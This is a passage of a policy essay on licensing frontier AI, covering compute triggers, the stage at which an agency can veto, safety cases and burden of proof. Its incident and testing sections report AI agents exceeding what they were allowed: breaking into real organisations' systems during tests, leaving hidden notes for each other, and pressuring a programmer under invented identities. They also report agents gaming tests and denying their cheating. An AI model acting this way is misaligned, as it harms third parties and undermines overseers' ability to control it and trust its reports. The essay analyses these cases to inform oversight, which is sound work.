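The duty to follow a framework makes a developer's voluntary promise legally binding until the developer changes the framework. It then has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Under the wording of the California law, a developer could apparently relax a rule on March 1, release a model on March 2 and explain the change on March 31. It would have to avoid misleading the public in the meantime, which might be hard with the old framework still on its website.

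Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* argues that the law's standard for catastrophic risk creates "a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate". The law defines catastrophic risk but requires developers only to assess it, describe how they manage it and report on it truthfully. It mentions "due care" only once, in the legislature's opening statement of intent, which imposes no duty.

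The Illinois audit doesn't fill the gap, since the auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework. The company that promised only a discussion could get a clean report as long as the discussion took place. If the audit finds violations, the attorney general can sue for a fine, but nothing in the Act suspends the model.

OpenAI's blueprint would demand more than the state laws on this point. It says companies should "implement appropriate safeguards" and face enforceable consequences if they fail to meet their safety obligations. If Congress wrote that into law, regulators could punish a developer for weak safeguards even though CAISI couldn't stop the release. The blueprint doesn't specify who would decide which safeguards are appropriate, and a lot would depend on that.

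### Liability and the White House accord

Liability makes a company pay for harm it has caused. It requires no licensing agency or advance list of dangers, and it can apply to models below any compute threshold. The New York and Illinois laws don't let private citizens sue over violations, but they leave other legal duties in place. A victim could still sue for negligence where ordinary law allows it, and might use the developer's published framework as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

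Liability should work best for harms that a company can afford, such as a $2 billion cyberattack. Like fines, it deters much less when the damage would exceed what the company is worth. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model caused their loss, especially if a criminal used a downloaded copy. OpenAI opposes "blanket safe harbors", which would excuse developers from responsibility. Khan replies that this is only a principle until a law specifies the standard of care, who can sue, and whether following the federal rules counts as a defence.

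The federal government has meanwhile turned to voluntary commitments. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for all AI, with President Trump on September 29, 2026, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Reuters reported on December 3, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors before they know the standards.

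The accord can bring outsiders into companies sooner than the Illinois law, whose audits begin in 2028. But because it is voluntary, it gives no auditor or official the legal power to stop a release. A company that broke its promise would have more to fear from another improvised export control than from the accord itself.

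## What a licence would attach to, and at what stage

The FDA approves a product, the NRC licenses a plant on a particular site, and the FAA certifies a design, a factory, each aircraft and an airline. A law on frontier AI could attach a licence to a model, a training run, a data centre, a use or a developer. Each choice leaves some dangers outside the agency's reach.

### Five things to license

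Licensing each model would work like drug approval. Officials would have a definite object to test and could refuse one model without affecting others. But developers now connect models to search tools, other programs and other models, and give them more time to work on a problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that capabilities and risks increasingly come from these additions. An agency that tested only the model might approve something much weaker than the system customers eventually use.

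A licence for each training run would let the agency act before there was a model to steal or misuse. But the agency would have to rely on forecasts, and it would miss developers who start from weights someone else has trained.

Data centres are easier to find. Belfield notes that many steps in the supply chain for advanced AI chips involve only one to three companies, while each nuclear good under international export controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers. But the same data centre can run a weather forecast or train a hacking agent, and inspecting the building doesn't reveal which. A developer could also train abroad.

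A licence for particular uses, such as diagnosing patients or screening job applicants, would suit the agencies that already regulate those fields. It would require paperwork from every business that adopts AI, which Ball and Ramakrishnan think can be more onerous than regulating a few developers. It also would not stop criminals, who won't apply for a licence, or prevent a model from doing something its user never intended.

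In a paper written before Ball joined the White House's science office, Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating mainly the developer. They cite banking and insurance, where risky products change quickly and the law regulates the company. The FAA's certificate for airlines is similar. Rules for a developer could cover risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as employees sabotaging safety systems or rivals stealing secret training methods. They would still miss a small company with a cheaper method.

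A developer's licence is also hard to take away. Suspending it could halt all the company's models at once, including those that hospitals and banks depend on. The FAA hesitated to ground one type of airliner, and an AI agency would probably hesitate longer. The agency would therefore also need the power to restrict a single model or activity.

### Who each trigger catches

Most laws and bills use training compute as the trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) gives the European Union's AI Act, at 10²⁵ FLOP, and President Biden's revoked order, at 10²⁶, as the main examples. Some proposals add a financial test. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a developer that has trained or begun training a model at 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

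Three invented developers show how much the choice matters. Birch has $20 billion a year in AI revenue and spends $5 billion on AI research and development. It trains an office assistant with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and the assistant does poorly in hacking tests. Cedar is a startup with rich investors and no revenue. It spends $700 million a year on AI, including $400 million on training. Its model, trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, can break into company networks. Hazel earns $40 million a year and has spent $50 million training a model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Hazel lets its model work for hours on each problem, which makes it as good at hacking as Cedar's.

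| Trigger | Birch | Cedar | Hazel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP (Sanders–Casar bill) | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 10²⁶ FLOP (FRONTIER Act orders) | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 10²⁶ FLOP and $100 million a year on training (ARI) | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| 10²⁶ FLOP and over $500 million in revenue (heavier state duties) | Caught | Missed | Missed |
| 10²⁵ FLOP, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion on AI research (Anthropic) | Caught | Missed | Missed |
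| Hacking ability shown in tests | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The two rules with the highest financial floors apply only to the harmless model. These cases are deliberately awkward, since the companies that spend most usually have the most capable models too. The floors are meant to exempt companies that can't afford to comply, but Cedar can afford to, and its lack of revenue doesn't make its model any safer.

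Testing for dangerous ability identifies the right two developers, but only after they have trained their models, so it can't be used to decide who needs permission to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that researchers still disagree about which properties are dangerous and how to measure them. Lawmakers could use compute to decide who must test, and the test results to decide who needs permission to go further. ARI favours a similar approach, starting with compute and having the regulator switch to a capability-based definition when one becomes workable. Hazel would still not be covered at the start unless the compute threshold were as low as 10²⁵.

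### Why a compute trigger wears out

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same level of ability with less compute, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the amount needed falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous skill takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, it would take 10²⁵ in about two years at the slow rate and in about seven months at the fast one. The paper concludes that the compute threshold has to fall, and that the approach would fail altogether if one consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model.

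Belfield, however, expects the threshold to rise so that it continues to cover only a few companies. A law needs a rising threshold if it is meant to cover only the leading developers, and a falling one if it is meant to cover every model that can help make a virus. Many bills set a single number without specifying which of these purposes it serves.

Computing done after training weakens the trigger further. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which did better the longer it worked. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Beyond Training* (2026) estimates that a skill requiring 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass may need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons for longer or makes many attempts. None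 of the existing thresholds it surveyed took account of the computing used to run models.

A developer can also build on someone else's model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for the original training. A law can count the original training compute too, as the FRONTIER Act does. That is harder when the developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, because the small model's own total may be low.

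Even adding up the total requires choices about what to count. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for its main training run, 1.5 × 10²⁵ for further training and 2 × 10²⁵ to have another model write practice problems. The total is 9.5 × 10²⁵ without the practice problems and 1.15 × 10²⁶ with them, so whether the law applies depends on whether computation used to make synthetic data counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan raise similar questions about failed runs that the developer restarts, and about future models that might go on learning while customers use them. A regulator can answer all of these questions, but companies will arrange their training around the answers.

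Despite its faults, compute is still the best measure officials can have before training begins, so it matters who can change the compute threshold. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill gives Congress the final say, the Sanders–Casar bill gives it to a department secretary, and the FRONTIER Act lets officials only raise the threshold. ARI would require the regulator to review its threshold on a fixed cycle.

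If only Congress can lower the threshold, it could be years out of date, but an agency free to lower it could extend its own power to thousands of companies that Congress never meant to license. LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* discusses two relevant changes in American law. Courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, and they expect Congress to speak clearly when it gives an agency power over a question of great economic importance. Congress would therefore be wise to grant the power to update the threshold explicitly. It could, for instance, let the agency move the threshold within the range of 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP if the agency published test results to justify the change.

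### Where the three agencies' vetoes begin

| | Allowed without permission | First stage the agency can block | Last stage it can block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | Making the compound, testing it on cells and animals | First human trial | Sale |
| Reactor | Design, tests without nuclear fuel, clearing the site | Construction | Operation |
| Airliner | Design, building a prototype | First test flight | Carrying passengers |

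None of the three agencies can forbid a company to invent something. The NRC comes closest, because a company needs its permission to build a reactor. Training a frontier model resembles building a reactor in that it is slow, expensive and hard to hide. But the NRC regulates a known physical hazard, whereas training is also how a developer finds out what its design can do. In that respect, training is more like making a new compound, which a chemist can do without the FDA's permission.

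A half-trained model can already act, unlike a half-built reactor, which has no fuel in it and can't irradiate anyone. Developers train models partly by having them carry out tasks on computers. If the sealed environment used for these tasks fails to contain the model, it can harm outsiders before its training ends.

All three agencies control the first exposure to danger: the first patient, the first fuel load or the first flight. The nearest equivalent for AI is the first time a capable model runs with access to outside systems, or with enough skill to gain it. That may happen during training, testing or internal use, months before release. A veto that began only at release would start later in a product's life than any of the three American vetoes.

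### A licence to do research

Britain requires a licence for research on human embryos. The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act* (1990) prohibits creating, keeping or using a human embryo outside the body without one. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses each research project and must be satisfied that the work needs embryos.

The Act also bars the HFEA from licensing a scientist to keep an embryo once it has developed the primitive streak, a line of cells that marks the future axis of the body. *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (Nuffield Council on Bioethics, 2025) explains that the limit is the appearance of the streak or 14 days, whichever comes first. Breaking it is punishable by up to 10 years in prison.

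Mary Warnock, the philosopher whose committee proposed the 14-day limit on human embryo research in 1984, defended the number as easy to enforce because "everyone can count up to 14", according to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026). Compute thresholds appeal to lawmakers for the same reason. But the British rule pairs the count with a physical sign. An AI law could do something similar by requiring a licence once training reaches a set number of FLOP or a test finds a listed dangerous ability, whichever comes first.

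For most of its history, the 14-day limit barely restricted researchers, because they couldn't keep embryos alive that long. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics notes that laboratories can now do so, and that they destroy embryos at 14 days because the law requires it. The HFEA has recommended a longer limit, but only Parliament can change the Act. In July 2026, the HFEA expected the Nuffield Council to report on the rule that autumn (HFEA 2026, board papers). Better laboratory techniques have made a limit set in 1990 restrictive, even though embryos develop no faster than they did then, and a compute threshold would become outdated far more quickly.

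The scheme shows that a democracy can license research itself without ending it. It is weaker evidence that an agency could judge which AI training runs are dangerous. The 14-day rule reflects moral concern for the embryo, and a laboratory that broke it would not endanger its neighbours. The HFEA also doesn't have to predict what an embryo will be able to do. The legal definition has gaps here too. Scientists can now grow embryo-like structures from stem cells, and British researchers adopted a voluntary code for this work in 2024 because the Act didn't clearly cover such structures.

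### China's veto at release

China applies its veto much later. Its interim measures on generative AI took effect on August 15, 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. The registration is formally a filing, but in practice companies wait for the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, to accept it before they launch. By the end of 2024 the regulator had registered 302 services.

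The grounds include the service's output, which must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite people to subvert the state. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to prepare at least 500 questions that a model should refuse and check that it refuses at least 95% of them. The model must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set of questions that it should answer, including some about China's political system and history.

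The measures exempt research and services that a company doesn't offer to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model of any ability and use it internally without registering. This makes sense if the main worry is what the public reads, but it does little about a model that escapes during a test. The Chinese system also shows that control at a single late stage can still be very broad, so American supporters of a release licence would need to limit the grounds for refusing one as well as the stage at which it applies.

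### The tests that reached real companies

In 2026 four American developers disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests. None of the incidents involved ordinary customers using a released product.

Most of the incidents came from the same kind of mistake. The contractor Irregular was testing the models with "capture the flag", an exercise in which a player must break into a fictional company's computers and find hidden data, but its test environments were mistakenly connected to the internet. Sabin (2026), in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, reported that Google's Gemini entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords, and stopped after identifying the companies as real. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, reported that Meta blamed a similar "misconfiguration"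 after its model exploited a flaw in another company's service.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a search of 141,006 test runs found six in which Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used stolen credentials to enter a security company's infrastructure. Anthropic at first called these mainly operational failures, because the models had been told that everything was simulated. After a deeper study, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its models had also explained away evidence that the targets were real and had acted recklessly. It also found a fourth incident, from January, that nobody had noticed for about seven months.

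The OpenAI incident was more serious because the models broke through the barriers themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces it to a research model not intended for release. During training in May, agents meant to work alone began leaving each other notes in an internal software store, and one found a way onto the internet. An OpenAI team saw some of this in late May, but the people who handled a related security incident in July didn't understand its significance. OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing. Within days, the agents had restored their message board and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's security staff raised the alarm on July 19, about seven weeks after the first warning signs.

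Control that began only at release would have come too late for all of these, and it might also have misled officials. Anthropic says the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour, but it had switched them off to measure what the models could do. An inspector at release would have examined the safer version with safeguards, although the more dangerous version without them had already been running.

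A training licence would not necessarily have prevented the break-ins. An agency reviewing OpenAI's plans in the spring would have seen an environment that OpenAI itself believed was sealed, and might well have approved it. Containment rules, a duty to report breaches and the power to pause a single project would have been more useful. If OpenAI had been required to report the unauthorised internet access in May, officials could have ordered it to keep those agents offline until it had found the cause.

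Government testing has the same problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access and ran a hacking challenge 122 times. In 10 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. One agent invented several identities and used them to try to pressure a volunteer programmer to accept malicious code, but the programmer refused. A law that required more testing before release would create more opportunities for such accidents, so the testers would need containment rules too.

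These cases are limited evidence. The companies and AISI reported no deaths, all the models were attempting hacking tasks, and some of AISI's tasks looked impossible to solve legitimately when they weren't. Eight per cent of those runs went wrong, but that figure doesn't measure how often a model would go wrong while writing ordinary code inside its developer's offices.

### What would settle the choice

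The incidents are good evidence for some control before release. Whether that control should begin before training depends on how well anyone can forecast a model's dangerous abilities. Developers could give CAISI sealed predictions before each large training run and compare them with the test results afterwards. If the predictions for the next 20 models were mostly right, an agency would have a basis for a training licence. If developers kept missing important abilities, the agency would be guessing and would do better to step in at the first tests of a partly trained model.

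CAISI could test whether compute is a good trigger for licensing by running the same hacking and biology tests on models trained with more and less than 10²⁶ FLOP. If the smaller models took years to catch up with the larger ones, a compute threshold with occasional revisions would be enough. If they caught up in six months, lawmakers would need to rely much more on models' test results.

Choosing between controlling testing and controlling only release requires better records of accidents. The 2026 disclosures came largely from companies searching their own files, and they rarely show how many hours of comparable work passed without trouble. Regular reports of containment failures, with the number of agent-hours at each stage, would show how dangerous each stage is. Independent teams should also try to get leading models to break out of sealed environments. If the models repeatedly failed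 to escape, the argument for controlling only release would be much stronger.

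## What a developer would have to prove, and what happens if the agency stays silent

At whatever stage a veto applies, officials must be able to tell an acceptable model from an unacceptable one. Daniel Carpenter, an FDA scholar, and Carson Ezell, both at Harvard, doubt that officials can do this yet. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) analyzes what makes drug approval possible and how much of it would carry over to AI.

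### What approval regulation needs

Approval regulation is a system in which a regulator makes a firm run tests before it goes further, then uses the results to decide whether it may. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. A firm that needs approval runs more tests than it otherwise would and follows the regulator's preferred methods more closely. Drug companies also want to stay on good terms with the FDA because it will judge their next drugs, and newer drugs earn the most.

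Carpenter and Ezell list six conditions that make this work for drugs:

- Officials can identify the product, which is usually a particular molecule.
- They know which firms are developing drugs.
- They have tests for the main dangers, such as liver damage, and can estimate how often each will occur.
- They can see that a firm is running the required tests.
- A firm can't easily develop and sell a drug in secret.
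- The industry has a manageable number of firms, and doctors and insurers help to enforce the rules.

These conditions are not fully met even for drugs. Companies promised 85 further studies of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later.

Frontier AI meets some of the conditions. It has few leading developers, and their training runs need large data centres. But American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and AI developers face nothing like that scrutiny.

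### Where AI fits badly

An AI model is hard to define as a product because fine-tuning or new software can change its risks after approval. If every customer runs a different version, an accident with one is also weaker evidence about the others. The FDA, by contrast, can pool the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same drug.

The possible harms are also hard to estimate. *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Carpenter 2024), an early draft of the argument, uses a formula from insurance. The total harm over a period is Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Yₙ, where n is the number of accidents and each Y is the cost of one. Suppose a drug damages the liver of one patient in 10,000 each year, at a cost of $200,000 per case. With a million patients, regulators can expect 100 cases a year, costing $20 million, and can weigh that against the drug's benefits. For a model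 that might help someone release a virus, regulators have no record from which to estimate the number of accidents or their cost.

Testers may not think of the accident they need to test for. Before the 2008 financial crisis, regulators ran stress tests that didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter suggests "speculative pathology", in which people and AI systems describe disasters that haven't happened yet, much as armies use war games. This would give testers more to look for, but an agency might treat one imagined catastrophe as an infinite loss, which no benefit could outweigh.

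AI risks can also spread, because a thief can use a model that its developer decided not to release, whereas a failed drug goes unused. Developers could also move to countries with weaker rules, and their models could still cause harm elsewhere. Carpenter and Ezell therefore think that international agreement matters far more for AI than for drugs.

Bad behaviour can spread between AI agents too. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on when they cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the cheating rate reached 94% when the teammate's cheat had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. An agency that tested each agent alone could therefore approve one that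 behaves badly in a team.

Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for effective approval regulation may not exist yet. They would learn first from registration, incident reports and better tests, and keep approval as a possible later step. The FDA's veto developed alongside pharmacology and statistics over most of a century. Carpenter and Ezell concede that learning first has a serious weakness, because the worst AI accidents might leave no chance to learn from them. *Certified Safe* cites their paper and also calls for some groundwork before licensing begins, so the two papers disagree partly about timing.

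### Trials, engineering tests and AI evaluations

A randomised trial can show that a drug works even if nobody understands how, because chance decides which patients get it and the groups should otherwise be alike.

Engineering tests, such as those for aircraft, depend more on understanding how each part can fail. The method works well for familiar failures, but it went wrong with MCAS because Boeing's engineers made a false assumption about how pilots would react.

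In an AI evaluation, testers give a model tasks and score the results. If the model breaks into a test network, they know that it can, but a failure shows only that they didn't get it to succeed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it. Carpenter and Ezell also note that training might teach a model to behave well in tests but not in use. Drug trials don't have this problem, because a pill can't change its behavior when it is being tested.

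Testers can use the method of a drug trial to answer some questions about AI models. They could give half of 200 novices access to a model and compare how far each group gets with a harmless substitute for a dangerous laboratory task. The result would be good evidence about that version of the model when used by people with that level of skill.

### What the tests of 2026 can show

Some tests show clear differences between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives the rates for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 (4.1%), SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and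 Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). The spread among Google's own models is a reason to judge each model as well as its developer.

An agency could use such a test to set a limit on the cheating rate, say 10%, and some of these models would exceed it. But there is no accepted way to convert a cheating rate into a chance of catastrophe, so the agency couldn't justify a limit of 10% over one of 1%.

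The same difficulty arises with safeguards. Gray Swan found that a single attempt to get forbidden help with chemical weapons succeeded 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% against Gemini 4 Neon. If each attempt were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 50 tries against Astra and 12 against Neon, but a developer might ban the attacker after three. Whether 1.4% is low enough therefore depends on how well the developer monitors its users, which this test doesn't measure.

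Cheating can also make the tests unreliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reported that all five models in a British study cheated on hacking tasks, and that most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI, which ran the study, treats its figures as minimums because the AI monitor that read the records may have missed some cases. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, found agents obtaining information they weren't meant to have, which can make a model look more capable than it is. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) partly addresses the problem by planting shortcuts in the tasks so that a program can reliably detect when an agent takes one, but this doesn't cover shortcuts that nobody planted.

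Models also outgrow tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026) reports that both models solved AISI's hardest simulated network, so the network can no longer show how much better a later model is. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards, so the result shows what they can do, not what the public can get from them. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) also reports that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

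The tests are thus better at finding a known danger than at showing that a model has none. They are better suited to a system where the agency can block models that fail than to one where developers must prove safety to get a licence. Supporters of a licence could conclude instead that a developer who can't show a model is safe shouldn't release it.

### Safety cases

A developer could try to show that a system is safe with a safety case, a structured argument of the kind Belfield proposes. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: the objective, the argument that the system meets it, the evidence, and the conditions under which the argument holds. Reviewers presume that the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

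Safety cases spread to many industries after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Companies had been following detailed design rules, which critics thought gave them little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) dates the nuclear industry's use of safety cases to 1965 and says a company should keep its safety case up to date until it retires the system.

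Britain relies heavily on safety cases. According to *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), nobody can install or operate a nuclear installation covered by the law without a licence, and the regulator can attach conditions to that licence. ONR tells its inspectors that most of these conditions set goals and leave the operator to work out the details. The operator must then justify its choices in the safety case.

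Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case for an AI model that anyone could use through an API. The objective is to keep the annual chance of an event that kills 1,000 or more people below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues that the model isn't capable enough to cause such an event, and supports this with tests for dangerous abilities. The developer leaves a margin for a year of better prompts and tools, and for some further training. Once improvements use up that margin, the developer must write a new case.

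This argument fails once a model has the dangerous ability. The developer then has to show that its safeguards will hold or that the model won't use the ability to do harm. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to show this reliably for much more dangerous models.

The numerical target is also far stricter than an argument of this kind can support. Suppose reviewers think there is a 1% chance that the argument contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the true risk is 1 in 1,000 a year. That possibility alone contributes a risk of 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000 a year, which is 100 times the limit.

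Safety cases are easier to adapt to new technology than fixed rules, and they make more use of what developers know. But they can be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders may not notice if a regulator is too lenient. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, supports requiring structured safety documents before a developer continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. The company's June blueprint places tests much later, before release. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

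### Three standards for one model

A safety case must meet some standard, and existing laws and proposals suggest three. One is the FDA's, under which a model's benefits would have to outweigh its risks. Officials would have to estimate the value of everything people might do with the model. They would also have to weigh benefits to some people against risks to others, whereas a patient who accepts a drug's side effects usually hopes to benefit from it.

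Under the NRC's standard of "adequate protection", an AI agency could not excuse a danger because it was expensive to fix. But the standard gets most of its practical meaning from decades of detailed reactor rules. An AI agency would start without such rules, so it would have great freedom to decide what the standard required.

The test in Anthropic's framework is whether there is a significant risk of catastrophe. It is the narrowest of the three tests because it leaves out bias and lost jobs, but somebody must still decide how large a risk counts as "significant".

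Suppose a developer called Rowan has a model that would be worth $5 billion a year to its users but could cause a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. Credible estimates of the annual chance of that catastrophe range from 1 in a million to 1 in 500. The benefits outweigh the expected harm if the annual chance is below 1 in 2,000 ($5 billion ÷ $10 trillion). The other two limits in the table are assumptions.

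| Standard | Highest acceptable chance per year | If Rowan must prove its case | If the agency must prove its case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks | 1 in 2,000 | Blocked | Released |
| No significant catastrophic risk | 1 in 10,000 | Blocked | Released |
| Adequate protection | 1 in 100,000 | Blocked | Released |

The strictest limit is one-fiftieth of the loosest, but choosing one over the other doesn't change the result. As with the heater's leak tests, the evidence is too limited to settle the question, so the outcome depends entirely on who has the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act would put that burden on the government, which would have to show only "adequate evidence".

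Better evidence would make the burden of proof matter less. If the estimates ranged only from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 20,000, the model would meet the first two standards and fail the third, whichever side had to prove its case. Lawmakers who expect AI testing to improve therefore have good reason to argue about the wording of the standard, but for now the burden of proof will probably matter more.

### When silence stopped counting as consent

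US chemical law has changed a great deal while its standard has stayed nearly the same. Under the 1976 notice-and-wait rule, a company could generally go ahead with a new chemical if the EPA stayed silent for 90 days. The company didn't have to test the chemical first, and the Government Accountability Office reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included health or safety test results. The EPA could demand more, but it needed grounds for concern, which are hard to find without data. A company that knew little about its chemical could therefore be better off than one whose tests had found a problem.

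Since 2016 a company has been able to make a new chemical without restrictions only if the EPA finds that it is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk". If the EPA has too little information to judge, it must restrict or forbid the chemical. If the agency misses its deadline, it has to refund the company's fee, but the company must keep waiting for a decision.

Congress kept the 90 days and the phrase "unreasonable risk", but told the EPA to stop considering costs when judging that risk. More significantly, missing information and missed EPA deadlines now count against the company. The drawback is that companies must wait while the EPA works through its backlog.

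Delay isn't always safer, because older chemicals stay on sale while a new one waits, even if the new one would replace something worse. The same could happen with AI. If an agency had held up Gemini 4 Neon, some customers might have kept using Gemini 3.8 Flash, which cheated nearly eight times as often in Gray Swan's tests.

### A review that runs late

Suppose an agency has 90 days to review Rowan's model, and Rowan applies on September 1. By November 30 the testers still don't know whether the model can guide a novice through making a virus, because it passed their standard test and they had to write a harder one. They finish on January 29, 60 days late.

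If silence counts as consent, as it would under OpenAI's plan, Rowan can release the model on November 30. If the testers then find that the model is dangerous, a stop order could end API access but couldn't recall published weights, and people would already have had the model for 60 days.

If silence counts as refusal, the model stays unreleased until January 29. If it is safe, its users will have lost about $820 million of benefit (60 days at $5 billion a year), and Rowan may have lost customers to a rival.

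The rule for agency silence also affects how developers and officials behave. If silence counts as approval, a developer has reason to answer questions slowly or to apply when the agency is busiest, and officials may respond by refusing any application they can't finish reviewing in time. If silence counts as refusal, officials can avoid a difficult decision by never making it, and the developer may wait months without a ruling it can challenge.

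Congress could use different defaults for different steps. A company can begin a small first drug trial if the FDA doesn't object within 30 days, but it can never sell a drug without the agency's approval. An AI law could similarly let Rowan offer its model to a limited number of identified customers through an API if the agency ran late, but not publish the weights without approval. Rowan could then cut off access on January 29 if the tests went badly. This would work for a model whose main danger is misuse by customers. It would be much less safe for a model that might copy itself to outside computers, because even a limited release could be impossible to reverse.

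## What wrongful refusals and wrongful approvals have cost

An agency with a veto can wrongly approve a product that does more harm than good, or wrongly refuse one that would have done more good than harm. A long delay to a good product is a milder form of wrongful refusal. With a given amount of evidence, an agency can usually make fewer mistakes of one kind only by making more of the other, as it would if it refused every product to avoid wrongful approvals.

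### An example with 100 models

Suppose developers submit 90 safe AI models and 10 dangerous ones for approval. Each safe model is worth $2 billion more to its users than what they would otherwise use. An ordinary review wrongly refuses 9 of the safe models and catches 8 of the dangerous ones. A stricter review refuses 45 safe models and catches 9 dangerous ones. The table adds the lost benefits to the harm from the dangerous models that are approved.

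| Harm from each dangerous model | Total cost with no veto | With ordinary review | With stricter review |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 billion | $20 billion | $91 billion |
| $10 billion | $100 billion | $38 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $2.02 trillion | $1.09 trillion |

If each dangerous model does $1 billion of harm, the veto costs more than it saves. Ordinary review becomes worthwhile once the harm exceeds $2.25 billion per model (the $18 billion of lost benefits divided by the 8 dangerous models caught). At $1 trillion, the stricter review is best, even though it refuses half of the safe models. So two people who agree on how often an agency would make mistakes could still disagree about the veto if they expect dangerous models to do different amounts of harm.

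The calculation also assumes that refusing a model prevents the harm. Refusing a drug usually does, but refusing an AI model may not if another developer releases an equally capable one a few months later.

### Thalidomide and the deaths nobody counts

Thalidomide is the standard example in arguments for a veto. It injured roughly 10,000 babies worldwide, about half of them in West Germany, where people could buy it without a prescription. The United States had at least 17 cases, some from tablets a drug company had given doctors for loosely run trials. Scaling the West German figure by population suggests that about 16,000 American babies might have been affected if the drug had sold as well in the United States.

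The refusal also did very little harm, because patients could take other sedatives. Few decisions are so one-sided. The FDA later approved thalidomide for a complication of leprosy in 1998 and for a blood cancer in 2006, with strict rules to keep pregnant women from taking it.

Critics of the FDA think that cases like this have made it too cautious. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article from the free-market advocacy group FEE, says that journalists can find the victims when the agency approves a bad drug, but patients who die for lack of a good drug lie in "an invisible graveyard". An official who wants to avoid blame therefore has reason to refuse too often. To find out whether officials do so, economists have had to estimate these unseen losses.

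### What the drug studies found

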